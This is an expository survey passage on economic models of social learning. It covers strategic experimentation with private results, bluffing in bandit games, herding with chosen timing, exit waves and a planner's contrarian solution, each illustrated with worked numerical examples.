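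Players can do better by not reporting their results for a while. Suppose two players choose simultaneously, with the costs and probabilities of the main example. If they must act alike until one succeeds, they should each try four times before giving up, which makes eight trials in all. With public results, they make between four and six. With private results, there is an equilibrium in which both use the risky arm for four periods without reporting anything, then reveal whether they have succeeded.

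Each player keeps experimenting during the silence because of what the other would conclude if he skipped a trial. If he skips any trial after the first, she concludes that he has already succeeded. She then uses the risky arm forever, whatever her own results, and tells him nothing, so he can learn only from his own trials. If he skips the very first trial, he cannot have had a success, and the equilibrium instead prescribes truthful reports from then on and the weaker experimentation that occurs when results are public.

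A player who knows that the risky arm is good has no reason to leave it, so it is odd to take a switch to the safe arm as a sign of success. Heidhues and colleagues acknowledge this and also look for equilibria with *pessimistic beliefs*, in which a player who switches to the safe arm reveals that all his trials have failed. This removes the threat of silence, but players may still want to keep trying if they were optimistic at the start.

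Suppose both players initially believe that the arm is good with probability 0.83. After seven failures of her own, a player who doesn't know the other's results still puts this probability just over one half, which makes another trial worthwhile for its immediate payoff alone. If she knew that the other player had also failed seven times, her belief would be 0.18. Each player is therefore willing to make seven trials before they share their results, and they give up if neither has succeeded. These fourteen trials are the optimum for players who act alike, whereas they would make at most thirteen if results were public. Keeping results private until both have finished prevents one player's failures from discouraging the other too soon.

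When the interval between choices is short enough, the equilibrium with the odd beliefs achieves the optimum from any starting belief at which experimenting is efficient. The equilibrium with pessimistic beliefs achieves it only if the players start out optimistic, however short the interval.

### Success or bluff

Renault and colleagues remove the messages. Two players take turns, and each sees the other's choices but not the other's results. A player who has had a success uses the risky arm from then on. When one player sees the other continue with the risky arm, she cannot tell whether he has succeeded or has failed and thinks another trial worthwhile. He may also have failed and be continuing so that she will believe he has succeeded and try again herself. If her trial works, she will keep using the risky arm even after he stops, and he will learn from this that the arm is good.

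A player can thus gain from one trial of her own by prompting a second one from the other. In the main example, suppose a player has failed so far, and one more trial will induce the other to try once. Her own trial succeeds with probability 0.2p. If it fails, the other's succeeds with probability 0.16p if p is her belief beforehand, but she learns of this a period later. Her trial is worth

2p − 1 + 9 × (0.2 + 0.9 × 0.16)p = 5.1p − 1,

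which is positive above 0.196. Renault and colleagues call this belief the *encouragement cut-off*. It lies between the lone player's 0.263 and the efficient 0.176. Like the encouragement effect of Bolton and Harris, it arises because experimenting now makes others experiment later, but here the other player reacts to a suspected success that may never have happened.

How well a bluff works depends on what players believe after an unexpected choice. Renault and colleagues require beliefs to be *reasonable*. If a player chooses the safe arm, the other must conclude that all of that player's previous trials failed. If that player then returns to the risky arm, the other must infer nothing from it. This excludes the odd inference that Heidhues and colleagues used to deter skipping. It also excludes a belief in their equilibria, where a player who has heard the other report a success keeps believing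 the report even if the other then switches to the safe arm.

### Why trials of a bad arm still end

Renault and colleagues prove that, in any Nash equilibrium, two players cannot keep each other experimenting forever, each attributing the other's persistence to a success and her own failures to bad luck. This holds whether or not the players' beliefs are reasonable.

The first step is to show that players cannot alternate between the arms for ever. Even if the next trial were certain to reveal the truth, it would be worth at most 2p − 1 + 9p = 11p − 1, so nobody experiments at a belief below 1/11. Eleven failures bring the belief to 0.079. Suppose there have been at least eleven trials in total and a player now chooses the safe arm. He would not do so after a success, so the other player learns that all his trials failed. If all her trials failed too, she knows that the belief is below 1/11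 and also chooses the safe arm. He then learns that all her trials failed, and nobody experiments from then on.

The only remaining possibility is an unbroken run of trials that never ends. Suppose that if the arm is bad, such a run occurs with some positive probability x. A player who has failed n times during the run compares how likely the history is in each state. If the arm is good, her n failures alone have probability 0.8^n, so the whole history has at most that probability. If the arm is bad, the history has probability at least x. Starting from even odds, her odds on a good arm are therefore at most 0.8^n / x. If x were 1%, these odds would fall below 1 to 10 after 31 failures, so her belief would be below 1/11 and she would stop, ending the run. For any positive x, enough failures would make her stop, so x must be zero.

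Continued use of the risky arm is evidence of success only if players who have failed sometimes stop. If they never stopped, players would learn nothing from seeing others continue, and each would have only her own failures as evidence.

Players do not stop earlier when results are secret than when they are public. A player who has failed is at least as optimistic as she would be if she had seen the other player fail every time, because he may have succeeded. In the main example, players therefore try a bad arm at least five times in total in every Nash equilibrium, but only finitely many times.

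### How many trials

Renault and colleagues have sharper bounds for *pure* equilibria, in which players never randomise. In a pure equilibrium with reasonable beliefs, if the starting belief is above the lone player's cut-off, the number of trials of a bad arm is at least the efficient number minus two and at most twice the efficient number. An earlier version of the paper, Renault, Solan and Vieille (2025), *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, gave the efficient number as the lower bound.

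The upper bound comes from the encouragement cut-off. In a pure equilibrium, a player who sees the other continue either learns nothing or becomes certain that the other has succeeded. If the arm is bad, neither player succeeds, and the players' strategies never lead either of them to be wrongly certain of a success. Each player's own failures therefore keep lowering her belief that the arm is good, and she stops once it is below the cut-off. The total number of experiments is then at most twice the number one player needs to reach that point, and this bound never exceeds the efficient number.

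In the main example the efficient number is seven, so the bounds are five and fourteen. These bounds are vacuous, because with these numbers the game has no pure equilibrium with reasonable beliefs. Suppose that after five failures both players choose the safe arm. Each then knows that the other has failed, both have a belief of 0.247, and the game in effect starts again. If one player then tries again, fails, and sees the other choose the safe arm, her belief falls to 0.208.

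If her strategy is to stop here unless she has succeeded, the other player would take another trial as proof of success and respond with a trial of his own. She would then want to bluff, because the belief of 0.208 is above the encouragement cut-off of 0.196. If instead her strategy is to continue even after a failure, he learns nothing from another trial and does not respond. She would then want to stop, because 0.208 is below the 0.263 at which a trial is worth making for its own sake. The players can resolve this only by randomising, so that she sometimes bluffs and he sometimes believes her. The same problem arises from every higher starting belief, because repeated failures always lead to a belief at which it occurs.

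Equilibria with reasonable beliefs always exist if players may randomise, but the bounds do not apply to equilibria in which they do. Renault and colleagues describe a case in which the efficient number of trials is two, players run one trial when results are public, and a randomised equilibrium has one, two or three. Players may therefore still stop too soon. For the main example, their results imply only that every equilibrium with reasonable beliefs has some chance of seven or more trials.

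Pure equilibria do exist for some impatient players. Suppose a trial costs 1, the prize is 20, a good arm succeeds one time in ten, δ is 0.5 and the starting belief is 0.593. With public results, the players stop after five failed trials in total, while the efficient number is six. With private results, one equilibrium has each player try five times whatever his results, for ten trials in total. Neither learns anything from the other until the sixth period, when a player who has failed switches to the safe arm and one who has succeeded does not.

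### Does secrecy help?

Ten trials are too many. We can calculate the discounted average payoff per choice from the formulas for these strategies, counting both players' choices in the order they make them.

| Second example (δ = 0.5) | Trials of a bad arm | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Each player alone, seeing nothing of the other | 5 each | 0.188 |
| Public results, trials in a row | 5 | 0.196 |
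| Efficient play | 6 | 0.197 |
| Private results, no messages | 10 | 0.191 |

Here keeping results private doubles the number of trials and lowers the payoff. Players obtain about 85% of the possible gain from playing together rather than alone when results are public, and about a third when they are private. Most of the loss comes from the four trials beyond the efficient number, which the players would not have made if they had known of each other's failures. The rest comes from learning of a success late. The extra trials make players less likely to abandon a good arm, but at δ = 0.5 a late discovery is worth too little to justify them.

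In the main example, players are more patient and secrecy can raise payoffs slightly. Renault and colleagues construct a Nash equilibrium in which each player tries the risky arm as often as he would alone, here five times, and then reveals his results by continuing or stopping. The average payoff is 0.260, compared with 0.258 for five public trials in a row and 0.273 for seven, the efficient number. But if a player deviates, the other responds by using the risky arm for ever. He would not always want to carry out this threat, and the equilibrium fails the test of reasonable beliefs.

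Without that test, secrecy can lead to almost any amount of excess experimentation. Renault and colleagues show that for some parameters players make many times as many trials as a lone player would, and more than twice the efficient number. A player keeps losing money because if he stopped early he would miss the other's results, which he is about to see for free. Even if players hold reasonable beliefs and do not randomise, the total can come arbitrarily close to twice the efficient number.

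The result that secrecy never reduces experimentation covers every Nash equilibrium, but the result that secrecy nearly eliminates under-experimentation covers only pure equilibria with reasonable beliefs. These do not exist if players are very patient, unless a good arm succeeds almost every time.

Heidhues and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion because their players can exchange messages. This lets them decide when to pool their results, so that they stop after the efficient number of trials. Without messages, a player can report a success only by continuing to use the risky arm, and a player who has failed can send the same signal by running one more trial.

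### Hidden choices and public breakdowns

*Learning to Disagree in a Game of Experimentation* (Bonatti and Hörner, 2016) studies a game that reverses both features. Players cannot see each other's choices, but everyone sees the results, and the only possible result is bad news. For instance, a new drilling method saves money but may cause an accident, which becomes public and proves the method unsafe. Players grow more optimistic as long as no accident happens.

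Each player would like the others to adopt the risky method first. If all planned to switch on the same date, one of them could gain by waiting a little longer to see whether the others had an accident. In the only symmetric equilibrium, each player therefore picks a random date on which to switch from the safe method to the risky one. The players' beliefs diverge even though they have all seen the same public record, because a player who switched early knows that the method has had at least one real test, while a player who has waited suspects that nobody has tried it yet.

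Visible choices help these players. If a player experiments openly and nothing goes wrong, the others become more optimistic and start experimenting too, which gives her a further reason to begin. But when news consists of successes, others who see her try and fail become more pessimistic and experiment less. Bonatti and Hörner report that in one of their earlier models, which had good news, players did better when their choices were hidden than in the equilibrium with visible choices where they respond only to the current belief.

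Breakdowns also change which mistake can last. Players who start using a bad arm eventually see a breakdown and stop. But if they are so pessimistic at the start that nobody tries the arm, they get no evidence about it and never use it, even if it is good.

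## Choosing when to invest and when to quit

In the herding models described earlier, each player decides at a fixed place in the queue, but firms can usually choose when to act. A firm with good test results can invest today, or wait a few months to see whether its rival invests and then decide with better information. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that firms tend to wait too long because a firm that moves early earns nothing for the help it gives its rivals. Chamley's book *Rational Herds* (2003) describes the shaky American recovery of 1993 in this way. People looked for signs of an upswing in what others were doing, such as how full the first-class cabins on planes were, and everyone could have been waiting only because everyone else was.

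### A two-player waiting game

*Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment* (Chamley and Gale, 1994) studies players who can each invest once, at any date, and cannot undo it. In a small example of such a game, a project returns +1 if the state is high and −1 if it is low, and the probability of the high state is 0.4. Each of two players has one private signal, which is right with probability 0.7. In period 1, each player invests or waits. A player who waits sees what the other did and can invest in period 2, but the discount factor δ = 0.9 makes any payoff then worth 10% less.

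A player with a bad signal never invests. Even if she learned that the other player's signal was good, the two signals would cancel, and her probability that the state is high would be 0.4, which is too low for her to invest. A player with a good signal believes that the state is high with probability 14/23, or 0.609, so her expected payoff from investing at once is 0.609 − 0.391 = 0.217.

Suppose the other player always invests at once if his signal is good. If she waits, she will see him invest with probability 0.543, which would raise her belief to 0.784 and make investing worth 0.568. If he does not invest, she gives up. Waiting is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.543 × 0.568 = 0.278, more than the 0.217 from investing immediately, so she waits. But he can reason in the same way. If both always waited in period 1, neither would learn anything, and she would do better to invest immediately than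 to earn 0.9 × 0.217 a period later.

In the symmetric equilibrium, players with good signals therefore randomise. If each invests at once with probability z, waiting is worth 0.278z, and players are indifferent when 0.278z = 0.217, which gives z = 0.78. A player who waits and sees no investment lowers her belief from 0.609 to 0.479, which is just below one half, so she gives up.

Chamley explains this balance in terms of regret. A player who waits loses 10% of the 0.217 she expects from investing now, or 0.022. In return, she avoids an investment she might have regretted. The other player fails to invest with probability 0.575, and in that case her investment would have had an expected loss of 0.042. Multiplying that loss by its probability and discounting by one period also gives 0.022.

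The same reasoning explains why a period without investment ends the game. If a player would invest next period even after seeing nobody invest, she would invest next period whatever she saw. She would then lose 10% by waiting and gain nothing, so she would not have waited. Chamley proves that this holds for any number of players, even if some are more optimistic than others. The game continues only if someone invests in every period, so it lasts at most as many periods as there are players.

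Shorter periods do not help the players learn. If they can react faster, they lose less by waiting, so the information they gain by waiting must also be worth less, and each invests with a lower probability. As δ approaches 1, z falls to 0.70. When both players have good signals, the chance that neither invests is 5% at δ = 0.9 and almost 9% when δ is close to 1. If δ is below 0.70, nobody waits, and both signals become public after one period, too late to be of use. Chamley also finds that players who wait learn exactly as much when some investments go unseen, because players with good signals invest with a higher probability. If one in ten investments goes unseen, that probability is 0.87 instead of 0.78.

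### Who should go first

In the symmetric equilibrium, a player with a good signal expects a payoff of 0.217, the same as if she could not see the other player, because losses from delay cancel everything she could gain from watching. If the players shared their signals at the start, she would expect 0.309.

Players do better if they agree on unequal roles. Suppose everyone knows that player B always waits in period 1. Player A then learns nothing by waiting, so she invests at once if her signal is good and expects a payoff of 0.217. Her choice reveals her signal to player B, who expects 0.278 if his own signal is good. B is better off than in the symmetric equilibrium, and A is no worse off.

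Wang's *Dynamic Equilibrium Bunching* (2011) extends this to any number of players with two-valued signals. In each period, one group acts on its signals while everyone else waits. If the group were too large, it would reveal so much that its own members would rather wait. If it were too small, it would reveal too little to keep the others waiting. With the numbers above and many players, the group has one member at δ = 0.9 and two at δ = 0.65. Wang proves that every equilibrium of this kind gives players a higher total payoff than the symmetric one if players with bad signals cannot invest. If players are patient, in one of these equilibria they decide one at a time until a herd forms, so the queue assumed in the first herding models can arise from players' own choices. The theory does not explain how players would agree on who goes first, since each would rather go later.

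Differences in expertise can determine the order in which players act. In a 1997 model by Zhang, players know the accuracy of their own signals but not of others'. The best-informed player has the least to learn from the rest, so he has the least reason to wait and moves first. The others correctly infer that the first mover had the best information, and they copy him (summarised in Nica, 2011, *Herding with endogeneous timing of decision*). Everyone ends up exactly as accurate as the first mover, as in a fixed order that starts with the best-informed player, but here they also lose time before the first move.

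### Surge or collapse

Chamley and Gale show that beyond some point, adding players only increases the number who wait and does not help the crowd learn more. If each player with good news invested early with some fixed probability, players in a large crowd could infer the state from the number who did. Everyone would then prefer to wait and see that number. So as the crowd grows, each player must become less likely to invest early.

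With 1,000 players and the example's numbers, each player with a good signal invests in period 1 with a probability of about 1 in 740. On average, 0.94 players invest if the project is good and 0.40 if it is bad. The chance that nobody invests, which ends the game, is therefore 39% for a good project and 67% for a bad one. These averages and the chance that nobody invests would be nearly the same with a million players. After one or two investments, the players who waited become more optimistic and randomise again. After three, a player with a good signal believes there is a 0.92 probability that the project is good, and she would rather invest now than wait, even if waiting one period would reveal whether it is good. All players with good signals then invest together.

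Investment therefore trickles until it surges or collapses. Very short periods make collapse more likely. When players lose almost nothing by waiting, investment surges only if they are nearly certain the project is good, and a period with no investment leaves players with good signals believing that the probability of a good project is one half. By Bayes' rule, the chance that investment in a good project collapses is then 9/14, or 64%.

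| Outcome with many players | Players move in a fixed order | Players choose when to move, very short periods |
|---|---|---|
| Good project: players wrongly stop investing | 38% | 64% |
| Bad project: players wrongly herd on investing | 11% | almost 0% |

Free timing thus almost eliminates wrong investment in this example, but leads to much more wrong stopping. A collapse is permanent because players receive all their private evidence at the start.

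The result depends on what players can do other than invest. In Chamley and Gale's game, others can't tell whether a player has given up or is waiting. In *Social Learning with Endogenous Timing* (Hauser, Murto and Välimäki, 2023), players can either adopt or reject a project for good, and everyone sees each choice. One equilibrium is a rush, in which everyone copies the first mover. In another, almost everyone in a very large crowd eventually chooses correctly, even though signals are bounded, but learning takes time. If both states are equally likely, all signals are right with probability 0.7 and a correct choice is worth 1, delay in this second equilibrium reduces the average payoff to 0.7, which players could have earned by following their own signals at once. Only players whose signals are weaker than the strongest ones gain from the option to wait.

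### Quitting when nobody can see your results

Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille (2007), in *Social Learning in One‐Arm Bandit Problems*, study when to quit in a game where two players each use a risky arm of the same unknown quality. Each sees whether the other is still playing but not what the other earns, and a player who stops can never return. The paper proves that in every equilibrium both players use cutoffs, meaning each stays as long as her own evidence is good enough.

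Murto and Välimäki (2006), in *Learning in a Model of Exit*, apply the idea to firms that have entered a market that may have no customers. Customers arrive at each firm at random if the market is good and never arrive if it is bad, so a single customer proves that the market is good. Suppose staying costs a firm 1 a year, a customer is worth 2, customers arrive once a year on average in a good market, and the discount rate is 10% a year. A firm that knows the market is good earns 1 a year on average after costs, which is worth 10 today. Each firm initially believes the market is equally likely to be good or bad.

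A lone firm with belief p expects customers to arrive at a rate of p a year, and a customer brings it 2 plus 10 in future profit. It stays as long as 12p is above the yearly cost of 1, so it quits when its belief falls to 1/12, which is odds of 1/11. Without customers, its odds shrink by a factor of e every year, so a firm that starts with even odds quits after 2.4 years. Murto and Välimäki show that no firm in a group quits earlier than a lone firm would, because it can always ignore the others.

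After 2.4 years, firms without customers cannot all quit together. If they did, a firm that stayed a moment longer could tell from the number of exits whether the market was good, since every firm would leave a bad market but ten in eleven would stay in a good one because they had seen a customer. Waiting a moment costs almost nothing, so every firm would prefer to wait. In the symmetric equilibrium, firms without customers therefore quit at random and at a low rate. Each further week without a customer lowers a firm's belief that the market is good, while each week in which no rival quits raises it. The exit rate makes these two effects cancel, so the belief of a firm without customers stays at 1/12. With these numbers, a firm's rivals quit at a combined rate of about 1.1 a year in a bad market and 0.1 in a good one, however many rivals there are.

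### How one exit sets off others

When a firm quits, its rivals learn that it had no customers in 2.4 years. For a rival that has also had none, this is as much evidence as its own experience, and it lowers the probability of a good market from 1/12 to 1/122. Every firm without customers would now like to quit, but they still cannot all quit at once, because each would rather wait a moment to see how many others do. Instead, each quits at random with a much higher probability than before, chosen so that if nobody quits, the probability of a good market returns to 1/12.

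In a large group, each exit then leads to an average of 2.64 further exits if the market is bad and 0.24 if it is good. Those exits lead to more in the same way, and the wave continues until a round passes without an exit or every firm without customers has left. In a good market, a wave averages 1.3 exits, including the first. In a bad market, at least ten waves in eleven end in the collapse of the whole market.

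Murto and Välimäki (2010), in *Learning and Information Aggregation in an Exit Game*, call the quiet periods the flow mode and the bursts exit waves. They show that the timing and size of the waves remain random however many firms there are. The firms together have more than enough evidence to identify the state, but they reveal it only through a few exits at a time, at random moments. In the model of Rosenberg and colleagues, by contrast, a player's evidence after one period may be bad enough that she quits whatever others do. In a large group, the number of players who quit at that point reveals the state to everyone else.

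### Right in the end, but late

Almost every firm in a large group eventually makes the right choice. If a good market lost a sizeable share of its firms, the remaining firms would soon see that too few were leaving for the market to be bad, and they would stay. In a bad market, no firm ever sees a customer, so firms keep quitting at random until all those remaining leave in a wave. Unlike Chamley and Gale's investors, firms here cannot get stuck, because they keep receiving private evidence while they are in the market.

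In the example, a lone firm would leave a bad market after 2.4 years. Firms in a group stay for 3.4 years on average, because a bad market collapses at an average rate of once a year after the first 2.4 years. The table shows a firm's expected earnings, discounted to the start, when the group is very large and firms can react immediately.

| | Good market | Bad market | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
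| Lone firm | 9.28 | −2.13 | 3.58 |
| Large group, each firm sees only exits | 10.00 | −2.85 | 3.58 |
| Large group, firms share their results | 10.00 | 0.00 | 5.00 |

A lone firm abandons a good market one time in eleven. When other firms are present, this mistake almost disappears, but firms also stay longer in a bad market, and the loss exactly offsets the gain. If a thousand firms shared their results, they would see the first customer within hours in a good market, and they would all leave after a few days without one.

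The averages for the lone firm and the group are equal because a firm that randomises is indifferent between staying and quitting, and quitting is worth 0. Once exits begin, a firm without customers therefore has an expected future payoff of 0, just as a lone firm would. Murto and Välimäki prove that no Nash equilibrium gives the firms less in total than the symmetric one. The firms can do better with unequal roles, as the investors could. For example, if there are two firms, A might quit after 2.4 years without customers, while B waits a moment longer to see whether A quits. A then expects 3.58, while B expects 3.90 because it abandons a good market only if neither firm has had customers.

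In the later version of the model, the market may suit some firms and not others, so a firm can have no customers even when demand is high. Watching others helps firms whose product suits the market, because they are less likely to give up, but it makes the other firms stay too long. Firms do not compete for customers in either version, but in the earlier paper Murto and Välimäki find that the main results still hold if each firm gets fewer customers when more firms are present, as long as a good market can support them all. If it cannot, each firm also has a reason to outlast its rivals.

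### The best date to invest, and sudden crashes

Sometimes players know that a project is worthwhile but not when to start. A firm may find no buyers if it launches a product too early and lose sales if it launches too late. In Murto and Välimäki's (2010) *Delay and Information Aggregation in Stopping Games with Private Information*, the best date is the same for all players, and each has a private signal about it. Players with signals for an early date move first. While nobody moves, all players infer that the others' signals point to a later date and push back their plans. When somebody moves, the rest learn that her signal was the earliest one still possible. They bring their plans forward, and some invest immediately, which can prompt others to follow.

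In a large group, almost everyone invests too late and at the same moment, so the burst of investment reveals the best date only after it has passed. If a sizeable share of players moved too early, the number who moved would reveal the best date, and each of them would have preferred to wait for that information. The same reasoning doesn't rule out moving too late, because a player who learns that the best date has passed cannot go back, whereas one who learns that it is still ahead can wait a little longer.

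*Business as Usual, Market Crashes, and Wisdom after the Fact* (Caplin and Leahy, 1994) models how a market can look healthy until it suddenly fails. Firms at first carry on with their routines, which keeps their private information hidden. As bad news accumulates, some firms eventually change course. This reveals bad news that had existed for some time, and the market crashes as other firms react. The paper applies the model to investment in an industry and also discusses the international debt crisis.

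Their model has infinitely many firms, each too small to matter, so actions reveal either nothing or everything. Murto and Välimäki object that the single sudden revelation results from this assumption. In their own model, any finite number of firms, however large, exits in a series of random waves, and only the last wave is a crash. In both models, actions lag behind what firms privately know, and a market can empty quickly even though its true prospects have not changed.

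### When secrecy speeds up investment

In the exit game, firms would gain from sharing their results. Klein and Wagner (2018), in *Strategic Investment and Learning with Private Information*, show that secrecy can instead help when players learn from what happens after someone invests. In their model, two drug companies decide when to launch versions of a substance that may be harmful, and each has one private signal about its safety. A safe drug earns a steady income forever. A harmful one also earns income until it causes an accident. The authorities then ban it for both companies and fine the one whose product caused the harm. Each company would like the other to launch first, so that it can see whether anything goes wrong before taking the risk itself.

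Suppose income is 1 a year, the fine is 10, a harmful drug causes an accident once every five years on average for each company selling it, and the discount rate is 10%. If the companies' signals are public, Klein and Wagner's formulas imply three ranges for the belief that the drug is safe. Both companies launch immediately if the belief is above 0.375, and neither ever launches if it is below 0.224. In between, each waits a random time, hoping the other will go first. Yet launching together immediately would be profitable for both at any belief above 0.167.

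Now let the initial belief be 0.36 and the signals be right with probability 0.55. If both signals are good and public, the belief rises to 0.457, and both companies launch. If one is good and one bad, the belief stays at 0.36, and each company delays the other's launch. If the signals are private, there is an equilibrium in which a company with a good signal launches immediately, whatever the other's signal is. It gains from waiting only if the other launches first, and the other may have a bad signal and wait too. Its delay would also suggest that its signal was bad, making the other more hesitant. A company with a bad signal may also launch early to encourage the other.

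Secrecy raises the companies' expected payoffs only when it shortens excessive delays. It can also lead a company to launch a drug it would have held back had it known about the other's bad signal. Klein and Wagner leave patients out of their calculation, so the result does not show that hiding trial data is good for the public. They contrast their result with *On Games of Strategic Experimentation* (Rosenberg, Salomon and Vieille, 2010), where players collect private results over time and cannot return once they quit. Publishing results always helps those players.

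### If players can change their minds

Waiting is valuable because investment is irreversible. In the two-player example, suppose a player could withdraw after one period and recover her whole stake. Each player would then invest immediately on a good signal and withdraw if the other had not invested. Each would expect a payoff of 0.309 after a good signal, the same as if they had shared their signals at the start. A partial refund would help less, because each player could still gain by waiting for the other to invest first.

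Reversible exit changes the customer example even more. Murto and Välimäki assume that exit is final because firms that could react quickly would otherwise use it to communicate, by leaving the market and coming straight back. For example, a thousand firms might follow the custom that any firm without a customer after one week closes for a moment. All thousand would close in a bad market, but about nineteen would stay open in a good one, so every firm would learn the state. No firm would have much reason to mislead the others, since its profits do not depend on what they do and closing for a moment costs almost nothing. The firms would then earn nearly 5 on average, compared with 3.58 when exit is final.

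Leaving works as a signal only if a firm can re-enter quickly and cheaply. A firm that has to dismiss its staff and give up its premises will not leave just to send a signal. Unlike the players who bluffed in the two-player bandit games, a single firm among a thousand has no motive to mislead, because its signal hardly affects what the others do.

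## Does information keep arriving when nobody invests?

Whether a mistake can last forever depends largely on where players' evidence comes from. The table compares herding models with bounded signals, bandit models in which one success settles the question, and the repeated game of Basu and colleagues.

| Source of evidence | Wrong investment | Wrong stopping |
|---|---|---|
| One private signal each, then only others' choices | Can last for ever | Can last for ever |
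| Use of the risky arm | Ends | Can last for ever |
| New private signals every period, whatever players do | Ends in every equilibrium | Ends in some equilibria |

In the binary herding model with tests that are right 70% of the time, players herd on the wrong action about 15% of the time in either state, and nothing corrects the mistake.

In a bandit model, players eventually drop a bad project because investing in it produces evidence against it. Players who give up on a good project never return, because they get no new evidence once they stop. In the main bandit example, where a good arm fails 80% of the time, players stop after five failures if results are public, so they abandon a good arm with probability 0.8⁵, or 0.33. Players who maximised their joint payoff would stop after seven failures and would still abandon a good arm with probability 0.8⁷, or 0.21. More patient players make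 this mistake less often. By the same calculation, a lone player with a discount factor of 0.99 stops after 14 failures and abandons a good arm 4% of the time, and one with a discount factor of 0.999 stops after 24 and does so 0.5% of the time. The probability stays above zero for any discount factor below 1.

Brandl, Huang and Jain (2026) point out in *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning* that a continuing flow of private signals is enough to ensure learning. This is why the cool-off equilibrium can rescue a good project. If each firm could profit from investing alone, its own tests would therefore end both mistakes. Wrong stopping survives in some equilibria of Basu and colleagues' game only because neither firm will invest without the other.

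### Herding as one person's experiment

Players in a herd never give up payoff to experiment, but they fail to learn for the same reason a bandit player does. In a 1974 example by Rothschild, a monopolist chooses between two prices without knowing how often customers will buy at each. He eventually settles on one price, which may be the less profitable one. Smith and Sørensen (2005) proved in *Informational Herding and Optimal Experimentation* that herding is a special case of this kind of problem.

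A single experimenter would remember every test result, while players in a herding model can't see one another's. Smith and Sørensen therefore imagine an experimenter who never sees the results. Each period she gives a machine a rule, such as "invest if the test is good". The machine gets that period's test result and follows the rule, and she sees only the action, not what it earns.

When the public belief is high enough, the rule with the best immediate payoff is to have the machine invest whatever the test shows. The experimenter then knows in advance what the machine will do, so she learns nothing from its action, just as a bandit player learns nothing from the safe arm. If she cares only about the current period, she chooses exactly as the players in a herding model do. A herd on the wrong action then corresponds to an experimenter who stops too soon.

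Easley and Kiefer proved in 1988 that an experimenter with finitely many actions and states almost always learns the truth, yet herds can go wrong with two of each. Smith and Sørensen explain the difference by treating the herd as an experimenter who chooses among rules of the form "invest if the signal is above x". There are infinitely many such rules, so the 1988 result doesn't apply.

### What a patient planner would change

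Smith, Sørensen and Tian (2021), in *Informational Herding, Optimal Experimentation, and Contrarianism*, ask what the experimenter would do if she cared about later players. As a planner, she decides how each player should respond to a private signal, and δ now measures how much the next player's payoff counts relative to the current player's.

At each point in the binary model, the planner either has the next player follow his test, which reveals its result, or lets everyone herd.

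| Discount factor δ | Surplus of good or bad tests at which the planner allows a herd | Chance that the herd is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 15.5% |
| 0.9 | 3 | 7.3% |
| 0.99 | 6 | 0.6% |
| 0.999 | 8 | 0.1% |

Some herding remains optimal because a player who follows his own test, and so informs later players, is less likely to be right. At a surplus of three good tests, a player who invests regardless is right with probability 0.927, while one who follows his test is right with probability 0.7, a loss of 0.227. Later players can gain at most 0.073 each, since the probability of being right cannot exceed 1. As the public belief rises, the loss grows towards 0.3 and the possible gain shrinks towards zero. At δ = 0.99 and a surplus of seven, the weighted loss is 0.01 × 0.297 = 0.0030 and the weighted gain is at most 0.99 × 0.0026 = 0.0026, so the planner must have stopped making players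 follow their tests by then.

For bounded signals in general, Smith and colleagues prove that the range of public beliefs at which the planner allows a herd shrinks as the planner's discount factor δ rises, but disappears only in the limit as δ approaches 1. The chance of a wrong herd also goes to zero in that limit. If there are more than two actions, a sufficiently patient planner never allows a herd on an action that is best in neither state.

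Their example of a professor and a student shows what a player gives up to inform the next one. Each sees a private signal between 0 and 1 and writes either a low-brow or a high-brow paper, earning 1 if it matches the state and −1 if not. The signal most favorable to the high-brow state doubles the odds on it. A selfish professor who initially puts a probability of 1/3 or less on that state always writes the low-brow paper, because even the most favorable signal can't raise the probability above one half.

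A professor who cares only about his student ignores his signal only when his belief that the high-brow paper is the right one is 1/5 or less. At 1/5, even the best signal would raise his belief only to 1/3, at which the student would ignore her own signal anyway. At a starting belief of 1/3, he writes the high-brow paper after any signal above 0.618, even though a signal at that cut-off leaves him only 38% sure that it is the right one. This lowers his own expected payoff by 0.097 and raises the student's by 0.060. If he gave both payoffs equal weight, he would give up less of his own, and he would ignore his signal at any belief below about 0.30.

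The altruistic professor becomes stricter about writing the high-brow paper as the high-brow state becomes more likely. He needs to be 42% sure at a starting belief of 1/2 and 47% sure at 0.8. Smith and colleagues call this *contrarianism*. The more popular an action is, the more a player should lean against it, because the unpopular action is rarer and so more informative. They prove that this is optimal in every period if the log of the private odds has a log-concave density, meaning that the log of the density is concave. Many standard continuous distributions meet this condition, but two-valued tests do not.

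Selfish players would need payments to behave this way. The planner can't base payments on private signals, but the next player's choice is evidence about the state, so payments need only depend on each player's own action and his successor's. With two actions in their usual order, a player earns more if his successor copies him. Smith and colleagues compare this to rewarding academics for citations.

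### Players who care about one another's choices

If all players shared the planner's aim, her solution would be an equilibrium. Smith and Sørensen conclude that players herd because they cannot convey their signals through a few coarse actions, and that selfishness only makes them start too early. But Ali and Kartik (2011) show in *Herding with Collective Preferences* that unselfish players may miss the planner's solution and herd exactly as selfish players do.

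In Ali and Kartik's model, a finite number of players choose in turn, and each may care about everyone's choices. Voters in a sequential election, for example, may care only about whether the better candidate wins. Ali and Kartik assume that everyone wants the others to choose correctly and that all players share one belief threshold above which they prefer more people to invest. They prove that *sincere behaviour*, in which each player chooses as if only her own action mattered, is an equilibrium.

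A player follows her own signal even when going against it might stop a herd from forming too soon. Suppose the odds are even, tests are right 70% of the time, and a player with a good test considers refusing. The worst news that could follow is a run of choices that makes everyone refuse. Later players would then infer two more bad tests than good ones, but she knows that one of the tests they count as bad was her own good one. There were really as many good tests as bad, so she would be no worse off if more people had invested. After any other sequence she would prefer more investment. Her investing never makes later players invest less, so she invests.

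Once a herd has begun, players expect to learn nothing from one another's choices and ignore anyone who departs from it. If a player sacrificed some of her payoff to reveal her test result, the others would therefore learn nothing. The planner's solution works because later players know that choices still depend on signals.

Ali and Kartik acknowledge that they describe only one equilibrium and that more informative ones exist in some special cases. Their assumptions also exclude games in which players want to match one another. The assumptions don't cover Basu and colleagues' two-firm model, because a firm in that model loses money if it invests alone in a good project.

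### A trickle of free information

A small amount of outside information can prevent permanent mistakes in a bandit game. *Undiscounted Bandit Games* (Keller and Rady, 2020) studies players who see one another's choices and results, and a free background signal about the risky arm. Diners, for example, can read restaurant guides, and research teams can read published patents. However weak this signal is, the players' beliefs converge to the truth exponentially fast, even if everyone always uses the safe arm.

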